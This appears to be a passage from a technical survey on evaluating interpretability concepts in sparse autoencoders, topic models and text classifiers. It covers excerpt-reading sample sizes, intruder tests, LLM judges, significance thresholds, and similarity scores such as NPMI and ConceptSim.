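Two such readers who agree on 91% of the sets have a kappa of only 0.5. Each pair of the three researchers in the Gemma study had a kappa between 0.48 and 0.66. Kim and colleagues found that the researchers differed mainly in how strictly they separated latents with a clear pattern from latents with none. A low kappa with this cause suggests that the instructions should specify how many exceptions a concept may have.

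### How many excerpts are enough?

Suppose that a reader checks n excerpts drawn at random from a concept and all of them fit. If a share q of the concept's excerpts is off-theme, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest share of misfits that the sample still allows at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten random excerpts, q is 26%, so a reader who finds no exceptions among them can't rule out that a quarter of the concept's excerpts are about something else. If there are still no exceptions, q falls to 14% after 20 excerpts, 5% after 59, and 1% after 299.

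The formula assumes that the reader makes no mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, even though the images showed easily recognised things such as lizards. If readers of text overlook 13% of the misfits, the limit for ten clean excerpts rises from 26% to about 30%. Wrongly rejecting excerpts that fit matters more, because a reader who does this 13% of the time will pass a perfect set of ten only about 25% of the time. If three readers with this error rate judge each excerpt independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 5%.

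A second theme is harder to find than a single misfit, because a reader usually needs at least two examples to recognise it as a theme. If the theme makes up 20% of a concept's excerpts, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance of containing no examples of it and a 38% chance of containing fewer than two. With a sample of 30, the chance of fewer than two is about 1%.

These limits assume a random sample, so they don't apply to top examples. For the Arabic-script latent described earlier, ten top examples would almost always all be in Arabic script, although most of the tokens that barely activate the latent are in other scripts. Top examples are evidence only about the strongest activations, so the share of misfits among weaker ones remains unknown.

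In the follow-up, Eklund and colleagues chose sample sizes that would put the estimated share of fitting articles within 10 percentage points of the true share, at 95% confidence. This takes 96 articles for a very large cluster and 88 for a cluster of 1,000. The clusters in their study of British news needed between 50 and 100. They divided each sample into sets of ten to avoid tiring the participants, and five people read each set. By the same calculation, a single set of ten has a margin of error of about 31 points.

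### What reading finds that scores miss

People who read the excerpts can report properties that a score wasn't designed to measure. In the follow-up, Eklund and colleagues compared people who read the articles with people who saw only ten keywords per cluster, which is a common way to evaluate topic models. Participants rated qualities such as how negative the content made them feel. The two groups' ratings differed significantly in 31 of 63 comparisons.

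One cluster was about a terror threat that led to the cancellation of Taylor Swift's concert in Vienna. Its keywords were nearly all about tickets, stadiums and fans, with only "vienna" as a hint, so people who saw the keywords missed the threat. Another cluster consisted of biographies of female writers. Several people who read the texts mentioned women when naming the cluster, but only one person in the keyword group did. Most of the others in that group wrote something like "education" or "literature". Both groups usually got the main topic right, so keywords may be enough if only the topic matters.

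The opposite error also occurred. A cluster of reviews of Reading Terminal Market in Philadelphia scored lowest on the keyword test because "reading", "terminal" and "market" look unrelated as separate words. People who read the reviews easily saw that they were about the same place.

Readers can also find that a concept has no common theme, even when its scores are good. Kim and colleagues compared their three researchers with a set of rules based only on automatic scores. The rules identified 10% of the latents whose excerpts had no coherent pattern, and classed 58% of them as well explained. The researchers identified between 67% and 87% in their sessions, partly because they were stricter and ended up classing 43% to 46% of all latents as incoherent. The correct answers came from one of the paper's authors, who had consulted a language model's reasoning, so they are an informed opinion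 rather than an independent standard. Still, the rules missed so many incoherent latents that good scores alone are a poor reason to skip reading the excerpts.

Readers can also miss what excerpts have in common, such as their style. In the first CIPHE study, participants often gave a cluster of financial advice a name such as "money" and overlooked that the articles were all written as advice. One of the researchers in the Gemma study found surface patterns, such as shared parts of words, easier to miss than shared meanings. Asking readers separate questions about topic, style and wording should help them notice these similarities.

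A reader who looks at one concept at a time will also miss problems that involve two concepts. One latent in the Gemma study responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and seemed uniform until a researcher compared it with a latent for "state". The first latent appeared to respond to every "sta" word except "state".

Time is the greatest obstacle to reading the excerpts. The researchers needed between 45 and 56 seconds to judge whether a latent's descriptions fitted its excerpts, so one person would need more than 200 hours for all 16,384 latents. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on each researcher's judgements and let it label the rest. The researchers' own labels had F1 scores, averaged over the categories, between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The latents in this comparison were harder than average,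 because the system had picked ambiguous ones for people to read, but the classifier's labels were still a poor substitute for reading.

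## Can a judge spot an excerpt that does not belong?

Readers often find a theme in a random set of excerpts, and nobody can mark those themes right or wrong. An intruder test has a known answer. The tester takes a few excerpts from a concept, adds one from outside it, and asks a judge to find the odd one out. The judge doesn't have to describe what the others share. The intruder should be easy to spot if the other excerpts share a meaning. If they have nothing in common, the judge can only guess, and the tester can calculate how often a guess will be right.

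### Word intrusion

The test comes from research on topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics. A topic assigns a probability to every word, and people usually interpret it by its most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether those words make sense together. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder that didn't belong, shuffled the six and asked people to find the intruder. Most people quickly pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". They tend to choose at random from "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" because the words have no pattern.

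The intruder was chosen at random from words with a low probability in the topic being tested and a high probability in another topic. This made it unlikely to fit the topic by accident, and ensured that it wouldn't stand out just because it was rare. Eight online workers answered each question, and the topic's score was the share who found the intruder. Guessing would find it 17% of the time.

Researchers had mostly judged topic models by how well they predict the words in new documents. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of model on articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model usually predicted best, but people did worst at finding intruders in its topics. The test itself may account for some of this gap. Chang and colleagues note that the model finds related topics, so an intruder from another topic may fit almost as well as the real members.

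Wrong answers can also be informative. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was a genuine member. Such a topic scores close to zero, below chance, because nearly everyone chooses the same genuine member. It is therefore worth recording which item each judge chose as well as whether the choice was correct.

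The same test works for groups from a clustering algorithm. In *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, Chang and McKeown (2019) clustered word embeddings with k-means and showed annotators four words from a cluster and one random word. The annotators found the intruder 53% of the time for words from celebrity news and 49% for words from reviews of professors, compared with 20% for guessing. For the eight tightest clusters in each collection, accuracy rose to 73% and 60%. *Scalable Models for Computing Hierarchies in Information Networks* (2016) uses a version called document intrusion, which replaces the words with the titles of seven documents from a group and one from outside it.

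### From words to excerpts

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose adapted the test to sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They used latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and built each question as follows:

1. Rank the excerpts that activate the latent, divide them into ten equal bands (deciles) and pick a band at random.
2. Draw four excerpts from that band.
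3. Draw an intruder that activates other latents but not this one.
4. Limit all five excerpts to 32 tokens.
5. Highlight the activating tokens in the four members. In the intruder, highlight random tokens, as many as the members have on average, rounded down.
6. Show the judge the five excerpts as a numbered list and ask for the intruder's number.

The latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the bands. With five excerpts, random guessing would score 20%. The highlighting matters because a latent often responds to only one or two tokens. For example, a latent for the word "Tuesday" could activate in excerpts about sport, politics and cooking. Without highlights, a judge would probably compare their topics.

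Paulo and Belrose were the human judges. Over 56 latents, they found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% in the highest bands. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. For many latents, then, the excerpts have something recognisable in common, even if it would sometimes be hard to describe in a sentence.

The judges knew the method well. They also saw several questions about the same latent, so they may have remembered its theme, though they shuffled the latents to reduce this effect. The scores for single latents are imprecise because most rest on 10 to 20 questions. With 15 questions and a true accuracy of 65%, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points.

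### When the intruder activates the concept too

If all four members come from one band, the test can miss a change in meaning between bands. For the news classifier's nuclear weapons latent, four strong excerpts would all be about nuclear weapons, and four weak ones would all be about international conflict in general. A judge could find the intruder in every set without noticing that the two bands differ.

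Paulo and Belrose therefore tried a version in which all five excerpts activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different band. If a latent has a single meaning that is either present or absent, excerpts from different bands should look alike and accuracy should stay near 20%. If the meaning comes in degrees, neighbouring bands should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier, and it shouldn't matter which of the two bands supplies the intruder.

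The results fit neither pattern. With the language model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy reached 51% when four excerpts came from the highest band and the intruder from the lowest. It fell to about 13%, worse than guessing, when the four came from the lowest band and the intruder from the highest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents can't be both all-or-nothing and monosemantic, and they find no clear evidence of latents that measure a perfect scale.

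The asymmetry probably arises because four strong excerpts establish a theme, so a weak one looks out of place. Four weak excerpts may not establish any theme, in which case the strong excerpt looks like the most typical of the five and the judge rejects one of the others. If so, the weak excerpts have less in common with each other, but someone has to read them to find out whether they express a milder form of the same meaning or something unrelated.

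### A test on text classifiers

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, used an intruder test to compare four ways of finding concepts in text classifiers. Participants saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one from outside the concept, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The study recruited 42 people online for this test and a set of ratings, and three people answered each question. ECO-Concept, the researchers' own method, learns the concepts along with the classification task. During training, a language model tries to summarise each concept and mark the matching words in new texts, and the training penalises concepts for which this fails.

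| Texts | ECO-Concept | COCKATIEL | Concept-Shap | ProtoTEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 77% | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Beer reviews | 75% | 63% | 48% | 50% |
| Hotel reviews | 77% | 67% | 48% | 48% |
| Film reviews | 90% | 83% | 63% | 68% |
| News articles | 90% | 77% | 68% | 75% |
| News on Twitter | 87% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Citations in scientific papers | 70% | 68% | 43% | 35% |

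Each method produced 20 concepts per dataset. With one question per concept and three answers per question, each percentage in the table is based on 60 answers, which fits the reported figures, all multiples of one sixtieth. The margin of error is then about 11 points, and ECO-Concept and COCKATIEL differ by a single answer on Twitter. But ECO-Concept scored higher than COCKATIEL on all seven datasets, and if the two were equally good, one of them would win all seven only about 1.6% of the time. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence about the methods, but three answers are very little evidence about any particular concept.

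These results also suggest the test is easy to pass. A language model found a clear meaning in only 60% of ECO-Concept's concepts for the Twitter data. If people had found every intruder in those concepts and guessed in the rest, they would have been right about 70% of the time. They were right 87% of the time, so they must often have found the intruder in concepts the language model couldn't summarise. Perhaps the language model missed some real themes, but people can also find an intruder when the other excerpts share no theme.

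### How a mixed concept can pass

Suppose half of a concept's excerpts are about tennis, half are about tax law, and the intruder is about gardening. The judge sees the intruder and four random excerpts from the concept, and recognises every topic. The judge picks the excerpt whose topic no other excerpt shares, or guesses between them if there are two.

| Members shown | Probability | Excerpts that stand alone | Expected accuracy |
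|---|---|---|---|
| Four on one topic | 1/8 | The intruder | 100% |
| Three on one topic, one on the other | 1/2 | The intruder and one member | 50% |
| Two on each topic | 3/8 | The intruder | 100% |

The overall accuracy is 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 3/8, or 75%. So a concept with two unrelated meanings can score well above the average of 65% that human judges reached on real latents. In general, if a share p of the excerpts is on one topic and the rest are on the other, the expected accuracy is

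1 − 2p(1 − p)[p² + (1 − p)²]

For a 90/10 mix this gives about 85%. With a perfect judge, the lowest score for a mixture of two topics is 75%, at an even split. Paulo and Belrose class latents above 80% as having a very high degree of interpretability, so a concept could reach that class with up to about 16% of its excerpts on a second topic. Three unrelated topics in equal parts would still give 56%.

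Real judges make mistakes, so actual scores for mixed concepts will be lower. But the calculation shows why a high score can't establish that a concept has one meaning. To spot the intruder, the judge only needs to see that it has less in common with the other excerpts than they have with each other. The three invented camera and battery reviews have only a family resemblance, but they would also pass, because a review of a kitchen knife would still stand out.

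Asking judges to sort the excerpts reveals more than asking them to spot an intruder. In *Evaluation of Thematic Coherence in Microblogs* (2021), three experienced journalists grouped the tweets in each cluster by subject and gave each intruder its own group. A judge given two excerpts on tennis, two on tax law and one on gardening would sort them into three groups, making the mixture obvious. If a concept's excerpts are split evenly between two topics, an average of seven out of eight random sets of four will contain both. With a 90/10 split, only about a third will, so finding a small second topic requires larger sets or more of them.

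### The intruder decides what the test measures

The choice of intruder sets the level of detail at which the test checks homogeneity. In a concept whose excerpts are all complaints about batteries that drain fast, a judge can spot a review of a frying pan by noticing that the other excerpts mention batteries. To spot praise for a long-lasting battery, the judge has to notice that the others are complaints. To spot "batteries died after only 3 months", the judge has to tell a fast drain from an early failure. The last two intruders are hard negatives, which are non-members that closely resemble the members. If the concept instead contained every kind of remark about batteries, a judge would do well with the frying pan review and badly with the other two. A score therefore means little unless the tester says where the intruders came from.

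Studies choose intruders in different ways. *Topic representation* (2018) used three kinds of word intruder: random words from the vocabulary, words from other topics, and lower-ranked words from the same topic. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, measured the effect of similarity in 330 word intrusion questions about philosophy of science. Each intruder ranked in the lower half of the topic's own words and in the top tenth of another topic's. Accuracy fell as the intruder's embedding became more similar to those of the topic words, but the correlation was weak (−0.145, or about 2% of the variation in accuracy). Correcting for it didn't change which of the six kinds of topic model did best. A wider range of intruders might have shown a larger effect.

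The instructions determine which aspect of the excerpts the judges compare. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) told participants to consider meaning and usage and to ignore spelling, pronunciation and grammatical function. This suits topics, but a latent that responds only to words beginning with "sta" would probably fail under these instructions.

Judges also need enough knowledge to recognise the theme. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns because early participants needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge, and Prouteau and colleagues hired philosophy students for their specialised texts. A low score can therefore be due to the judges or the instructions as well as the concept.

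### Clues that have nothing to do with meaning

An intruder can stand out for reasons other than its meaning. If four excerpts are one line each and the fifth is a paragraph, the judge can choose by length. If the members all come from novels and the intruder comes from an encyclopaedia, the judge may be able to choose by style. Testers can prevent this by matching the intruder to the members, as Paulo and Belrose did for length and Prouteau and colleagues did for average word frequency.

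Highlighting is harder to match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the excerpt test to a model that predicts protein structure. Each excerpt was a stretch of 33 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, centred on the position where the latent was most active. They first considered giving the intruder the same number of highlights as the other excerpts, but at random positions. Choosing the excerpt whose centre wasn't highlighted could then find the intruder 80% of the time, without reading the amino acids.

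Jedryszek and Crook solved most of the problem by copying the highlight positions from another genuine excerpt onto the intruder. A rule based on positions alone then scored 20.4%, almost exactly the guessing rate. Small differences in the number of highlights remained, and the judge, a version of Claude, seems to have used them. It was right 48% of the time when the intruder's number of highlights was the clear outlier, compared with 32% otherwise. They estimate that these differences added about 3 percentage points to the judge's overall accuracy of 34%.

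Paulo and Belrose also placed highlights at random in their intruders. This gives the judge fewer clues if the active tokens aren't always in the middle of an excerpt. But the judge could still use the spacing of the highlights, because active tokens sometimes occur side by side, while random highlights are usually scattered. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found the same kind of clue in a related test called fuzzing, where a language model decides whether highlighted tokens match a written description. A rule that accepted an excerpt whenever its highlights formed one unbroken run was right 92% of the time for latents from GPT-2 and 73% for latents from Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing.

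Judges don't necessarily use a clue just because it is in the data. Chen found an even better rule for GPT-2, based on the number of highlights, but neither of the two language models in a follow-up test relied on that number. To find out how much a clue could matter, researchers can run a simple rule on the same questions and report its score beside the judge's.

A judge can pick out the intruder using a feature that the members really do share but that is simpler than the meaning the tester is looking for. Jedryszek and Crook wanted to find latents for biological functions, such as binding zinc. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted scored 36%, and the judge scored 34%. In 150 questions, the intruder happened to have the same most common highlighted amino acid as the members. The judge's accuracy was 15% on these questions and 35% on the other questions about the same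 latents.

The judge therefore mostly detected a shared amino acid, which is a real common property but does not show the amino acid's function. The same problem arises in text when all the excerpts grouped under a latent contain the word "bank". An intruder without that word is easy to spot whether the excerpts are about rivers or money. To test for the meaning "financial institution", the intruder should contain "bank" in the sense of a riverbank.

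### Can a language model be the judge?

Paying people to answer a few questions about each of thousands of latents would be expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge. *S2WTM* (2025), for example, used GPT-4 to find word intruders. An LLM judge is useful only if it gives high scores to the same concepts as people do.

Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to people and to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the 56 latents in a similar order to the humans, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between their scores. On a set of 40 latents, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. Each latent's score was based on only three to five questions. Scores computed by comparing embeddings, without a judge, had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores.

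Smaller models can be much worse judges. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores. The four larger models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores and 0.85 to 0.91 with each other. They may correlate more with each other because they share tendencies that people don't have. But the human scores were based on far fewer questions, and the extra noise alone would lower their correlations.

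Although the language models' scores correlated highly with the human judge's, they were mostly lower, so a pass mark chosen for people would reject more latents with an LLM judge. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that the models aren't relying on complicated patterns that people can't see. That is reasonable for these latents, but the protein study shows that a judge can also succeed by using a pattern that is too simple.

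An LLM judge can also fail for technical reasons. Jedryszek and Crook tested theirs on 20 latents that were known to respond to a single kind of amino acid. When they limited answers to 16 tokens, accuracy was 17%, as if the latents were meaningless. When they allowed 512 tokens, so that the model could reason before it answered, accuracy rose to 97%. They found the fault only because low scores for every latent made them suspicious and they built a test set with known answers.

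They also built questions in which all five excerpts came from different latents, so there was no right answer. The judge scored 17% on these, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Running both kinds of control before the real test takes little effort and would catch most faults in the procedure. In a human study, Prouteau and colleagues similarly mixed in questions with very obvious intruders to check that their annotators were paying attention.

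The order of the excerpts also affects the judge's answer. In the protein study, accuracy rose from 28% when the intruder came first to 40% when it came last. Placing the intruder at random stops this effect from favouring particular concepts, but the effect still adds noise.

### How many correct answers are enough?

With five excerpts per question, a judge who guesses has a 20% chance of being right each time. The probability of at least c correct answers in n questions is

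P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from c to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. A common rule is to accept a concept if this probability is below 0.05. For ten questions, four correct answers aren't enough, because guessing produces four or more 12% of the time. Five are enough, with a probability of 0.033.

| Questions per concept | Correct answers needed | Accuracy needed | Probability by guessing | Expected passes among 10,000 meaningless concepts |
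|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.033 | about 330 |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.032 | about 320 |
| 50 | 16 | 32% | 0.031 | about 310 |
| 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.034 | about 340 |

The last column shows why the number of concepts matters. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, and if 10,000 of them were meaningless, about 330 would pass a ten-question test by luck. A researcher who displayed only the latents that passed would present some of these as discoveries. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the number of lucky passes on its own, because the accuracy required to pass falls at the same time.

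One remedy is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of concepts, which keeps the chance of even one false pass below 5%. With 10,000 concepts and ten questions each, the judge then needs nine correct answers, and many good concepts will fail. Accepting some false passes and estimating their share is often more practical. If 3,000 of the 10,000 concepts pass with five or more correct answers, at most about 330 of these, or 11%, are likely to be lucky guesses. Retesting the concepts that passed with new excerpts would remove nearly all of the lucky ones.

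Another remedy is to keep a fixed pass mark and ask more questions. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 50%, only about 26 in 10,000 meaningless concepts would pass. Jedryszek and Crook used this pass mark with 24 to 54 questions per latent, and 17 of their 141 latents reached it. Under the weaker standard of beating chance at the 0.05 level, 61 passed. Guessing alone would produce about seven passes among 141 meaningless latents, so for most of the 61, the excerpts within each latent probably do have something in common, but often too little for the judge to find the intruder even half the time.

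The stricter pass mark also has a drawback, because it can reject latents that other evidence supports. A latent for zinc-binding sites scored 42% and failed, although a separate check against a protein database found its activations six times as concentrated at such sites as chance would predict.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Eight people who answer the same question don't provide eight independent tests of a concept, because one odd member such as "taxis" can mislead them all, so new excerpts are more useful than additional judges. The number of judges needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* chose the number by simulating answers for coherent and incoherent topics before recruiting them.

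All of these thresholds compare the judges' accuracy with pure guessing, so a concept that mixes two themes can still pass. If the mix is even, a perfect judge has an expected accuracy of 75%, and gets at least five out of ten right about 98% of the time and nine or ten right 24% of the time. To rule out a second theme, a tester has to look at which members the judges mistook for intruders, or ask the judges to sort the excerpts.

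## Do similarity scores measure shared meaning?

An intruder test needs a judge to answer many questions about every concept. A similarity score replaces the judge with a calculation. It rates how alike each pair of excerpts or words is, then averages the ratings over the concept. This takes little enough computation to cover every latent of a large sparse autoencoder. According to Le Bail and colleagues, human evaluation is hard to reproduce and an LLM judge is sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Similarity scores avoid both problems. But a high score shows only that the excerpts are alike in whatever the calculation compares, which may not be their meaning.

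### Counting words that occur together

The older measures come from topic models, where a concept is a list of top words. They assume that words about the same subject tend to occur near each other. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(v, w) = log[P(v, w) / (P(v)P(w))] / −log P(v, w)

P(w) is the share of text windows that contain the word w, and P(v, w) is the share that contain both words. A window is often ten words long, and the counts come from a reference collection such as Wikipedia. Suppose two words each appear in 1% of windows. If they are independent, they share 0.01% of windows and their NPMI is 0. If they share 0.1%, ten times as many, their NPMI is log 10 / log 1000, or about 0.33. If they always occur together, it is 1. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of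 its top words.

A related measure, C_V, describes each of the n top words by a list of its NPMI values with all of them, vᵢ = (NPMI(wᵢ, w₁), …, NPMI(wᵢ, wₙ)). It then measures how closely each list points in the same direction as the sum of all the lists:

C_V = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, v₁ + … + vₙ)

The cosine (cos) of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. C_V, which has a recommended window of 110 words, can give a high score to two words that rarely appear in the same window, such as "film" and "movie", if both often occur with "actor" and "director".

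By 2021, researchers relied almost completely on such measures. For *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Alexander Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. Only about a quarter named the reference collection used to compute their scores, although a different collection can change the result.

They then compared a classical topic model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. At least fifteen people judged each topic, either by finding an intruder word or by rating how related its words were. A neural model called Dirichlet-VAE scored clearly higher on NPMI than the other two models. People were also best at finding intruders in its topics, but they rated the classical model's topics higher. Across both collections, with Wikipedia as the reference, NPMI and C_V each had a Spearman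 correlation of 0.40 with intruder accuracy. Their correlations with the ratings were 0.44 for NPMI and 0.42 for C_V.

To find out how often the automatic measures would wrongly show one model to be better, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. When a measure found a significant difference between the sets, the human scores showed no significant difference in 19% to 48% of those cases, depending on the measure and the data.

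Specialised vocabulary explains part of the disagreement. One Dirichlet-VAE topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo", "qtr" and "nyse". Its NPMI is 0.56, but people rated it 1.6 out of 3. A topic with "medicaid", "hospitals" and "uninsured" has an NPMI of only 0.13, but people rated it 2.8, and 96% found the intruder. The abbreviations probably appear side by side in every report, while words about health insurance can be closely related without appearing within ten words of each other.

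The people were sometimes wrong, since many of them didn't recognise the subject that the abbreviations share. They knew the words in the Dirichlet-VAE's topics only about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. But even without the answers from people who didn't know the words, the automatic measures exaggerated the differences between models.

### Averaging the similarity of excerpts

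Newer measures compare the embeddings of whole excerpts. The cosine of two embeddings x and y depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Le Bail and colleagues use it in ConceptSim, which is the average cosine over all pairs of sentences that activate a concept. For a concept with N such sentences,

ConceptSim = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

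Here eᵢ is the embedding of sentence i from Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The concept's activations are clustered into a low and a high group, and only sentences in the high group count as activating the concept. ConceptSim therefore doesn't test whether sentences with weaker activations have the same meaning.

Sentence-BERT is separate from the classifier that the concepts come from. This matters because k-means, for example, groups excerpts whose embeddings are close together, so its groups will score well in those same embeddings even if the closeness has nothing to do with meaning. An outside encoder provides a more independent check, but if topic affects its embeddings more than judgement does, even the Amazon cluster that mixes praise and complaints about batteries will get a high score.

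The MonoSemanticity score (MS) avoids a strict cut-off by weighting each pair by its activations. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced it for images. They scale a latent's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then use these scaled values aᵢ as weights:

MS = Σ aᵢaⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ, both summed over all pairs i < j

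The formula printed in their paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. By that formula, a latent fully active on 1% of images and inactive on the rest could score at most about 0.0001, but the paper reports scores up to 1.00. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) follow the released code, which computes the weighted average above.

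The weights greatly reduce the influence of weak activations. Suppose a latent has a scaled activation of 1 on ten images and 0.1 on another ninety. Pairs of weakly activating images make up 81% of all pairs but carry 23% of the weight, slightly less than the 45 pairs of strongly activating images. If the strong images all show parrots and the weak ones show a mixture of things, the weak ones will lower the score much less than they would in an unweighted average.

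The similarity measure in the formula determines what the score tests, and it doesn't have to come from an image encoder. Benson and colleagues, who study sparse autoencoders trained on embeddings of satellite images, also apply another team's geographic version of the score. It replaces the cosine with exp(−d/500 km), where d is the distance between two places. A latent for airports could score well on appearance and poorly on location, because airports look alike but are spread around the world.

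### What the average hides

Suppose that a concept has ten excerpts, five about tennis and five about tax law. Two excerpts on the same theme have a cosine of 0.6, and two on different themes have a cosine of 0.2. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a theme and 25 are across themes, so the average is

(20 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.2) / 45 = 17/45 = 0.38

A concept with one loose theme, in which every pair of excerpts has a cosine similarity of 0.38, gets the same score. A concept with seven excerpts on one theme and three that resemble neither the theme nor each other gets nearly the same score, differing only in the second decimal.

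| Concept | Average cosine | Standard deviation of the pairs | Result of splitting with k-means (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loose theme | 0.38 | 0 | Two groups with 0.38 inside and between them |
| Two themes of five | 0.38 | 0.20 | Two groups with 0.6 inside and 0.2 between them |
| One theme of seven, three strays | 0.39 | 0.20 | A group of seven with 0.6 inside, a group of three with 0.2 inside, and 0.2 between them |

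The standard deviation separates the loose theme from the other two concepts, but it can't distinguish two themes from one theme with stray excerpts. Clustering the excerpts within each concept distinguishes all three.

A short calculation shows why the average can't do this. If every embedding is scaled to length one and m is their mean, the average cosine is

(N‖m‖² − 1) / (N − 1)

The score therefore depends only on the number of excerpts and the length of their mean embedding, not on how the excerpts are arranged around that mean.

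A small second theme is particularly easy to miss. With the same cosines and many excerpts, a concept that has a share p of its excerpts on one theme and the rest on another scores about

0.2 + 0.4[p² + (1 − p)²]

A pure concept scores 0.60, and a concept in which a tenth of the excerpts are about something else scores 0.53. A reader could detect the mixture from the second score only by comparing it with the score of a pure concept on the same theme.

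In real data, the cosines within a single loose theme also vary. K-means always returns two groups when set to two clusters, so excerpts will usually be slightly more similar within the groups than between them. A tester can run the same split on concepts known to have a single theme to see how large this difference in similarity is for them. If the difference is clearly larger in the new concept, the next step is to read both groups, which may cover two subjects or the same subject in two styles.

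### Comparing members with non-members

A score of 0.38 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated excerpts are. Paulo and Belrose build this comparison into a measure called example embedding scoring, which they propose in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* as a faster alternative to their intruder test. They draw a set of excerpts that activate a latent, E₊, and a set that don't, E₋. They also draw one more excerpt of each kind, q₊ and q₋, and measure how much closer each is to its own set:

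Δ₊ = average cos(q₊, E₊) − average cos(q₊, E₋)  
Δ₋ = average cos(q₋, E₋) − average cos(q₋, E₊)

They repeat this with different excerpts and compute an AUC from the differences. Random guessing would again score 0.5. All the activating excerpts in a set come from the same tenth of the latent's activations.

The comparison provides a baseline, but a mixed concept can still score well. In the tennis and tax law example, an extra excerpt about tennis has a cosine of 0.6 with half of the concept's excerpts and 0.2 with the other half, or 0.4 on average. If its average cosine with unrelated excerpts is 0.1, Δ₊ is 0.3. As in an intruder test, the choice of non-members also determines how fine a distinction in meaning the comparison tests.

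### Do the scores agree with people?

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Concept-based Explanations of Language Models*, tested several similarity measures the way psychologists test a questionnaire, checking whether each gives stable results (reliability) and agrees with human judgement (validity). They used 100 neurons and 100 SAE latents from a small language model, Pythia-70M, as the concepts. For each concept, they collected the tokens that activated it most and the nearby words that contributed most to the activation, then measured how similar these were to each other.

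The researchers tested reliability by computing each measure on ten batches of text and requiring a consistency of at least 0.9 between batches. Two measures based on word co-occurrence, UCI and UMass, fell below that threshold. UCI is an earlier version of NPMI without the normalisation, and UMass is closely related. An automatic score that relied on GPT-4 failed a different test, because its results differed noticeably when the researchers ran it twice on the same concepts.

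To test the scores' validity, three people rated each concept's readability from 1 to 5. The average cosine had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with these ratings, compared with 0.70 for the GPT-4 score, and was slightly ahead on two other correlation measures. The two scores therefore agreed with people about equally well, although Li and colleagues say the cosine agrees more strongly. The cosine's main advantage was that it was cheaper, since GPT-4 cost about a dollar per concept. The choice of formula mattered a great deal, as the straight-line distance between the same embeddings had a correlation of only 0.27.

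The cosine still agreed with human raters less than they agreed with each other. Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two rankings agree about which of two concepts is better, was between 0.74 and 0.81 for pairs of human raters and 0.56 between the cosine and the human ratings. Some of the cosine's agreement with the ratings may come from the choice of concepts. SAE latents scored higher than neurons on every measure, so a score that could only tell latents from neurons would correlate positively with the ratings.

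Example embedding scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human accuracy in the intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, compared with 0.84 for an LLM judge. With only 56 latents, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.25 to 0.66 for the embeddings and 0.74 to 0.90 for the judge. But they don't overlap, so the judge's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

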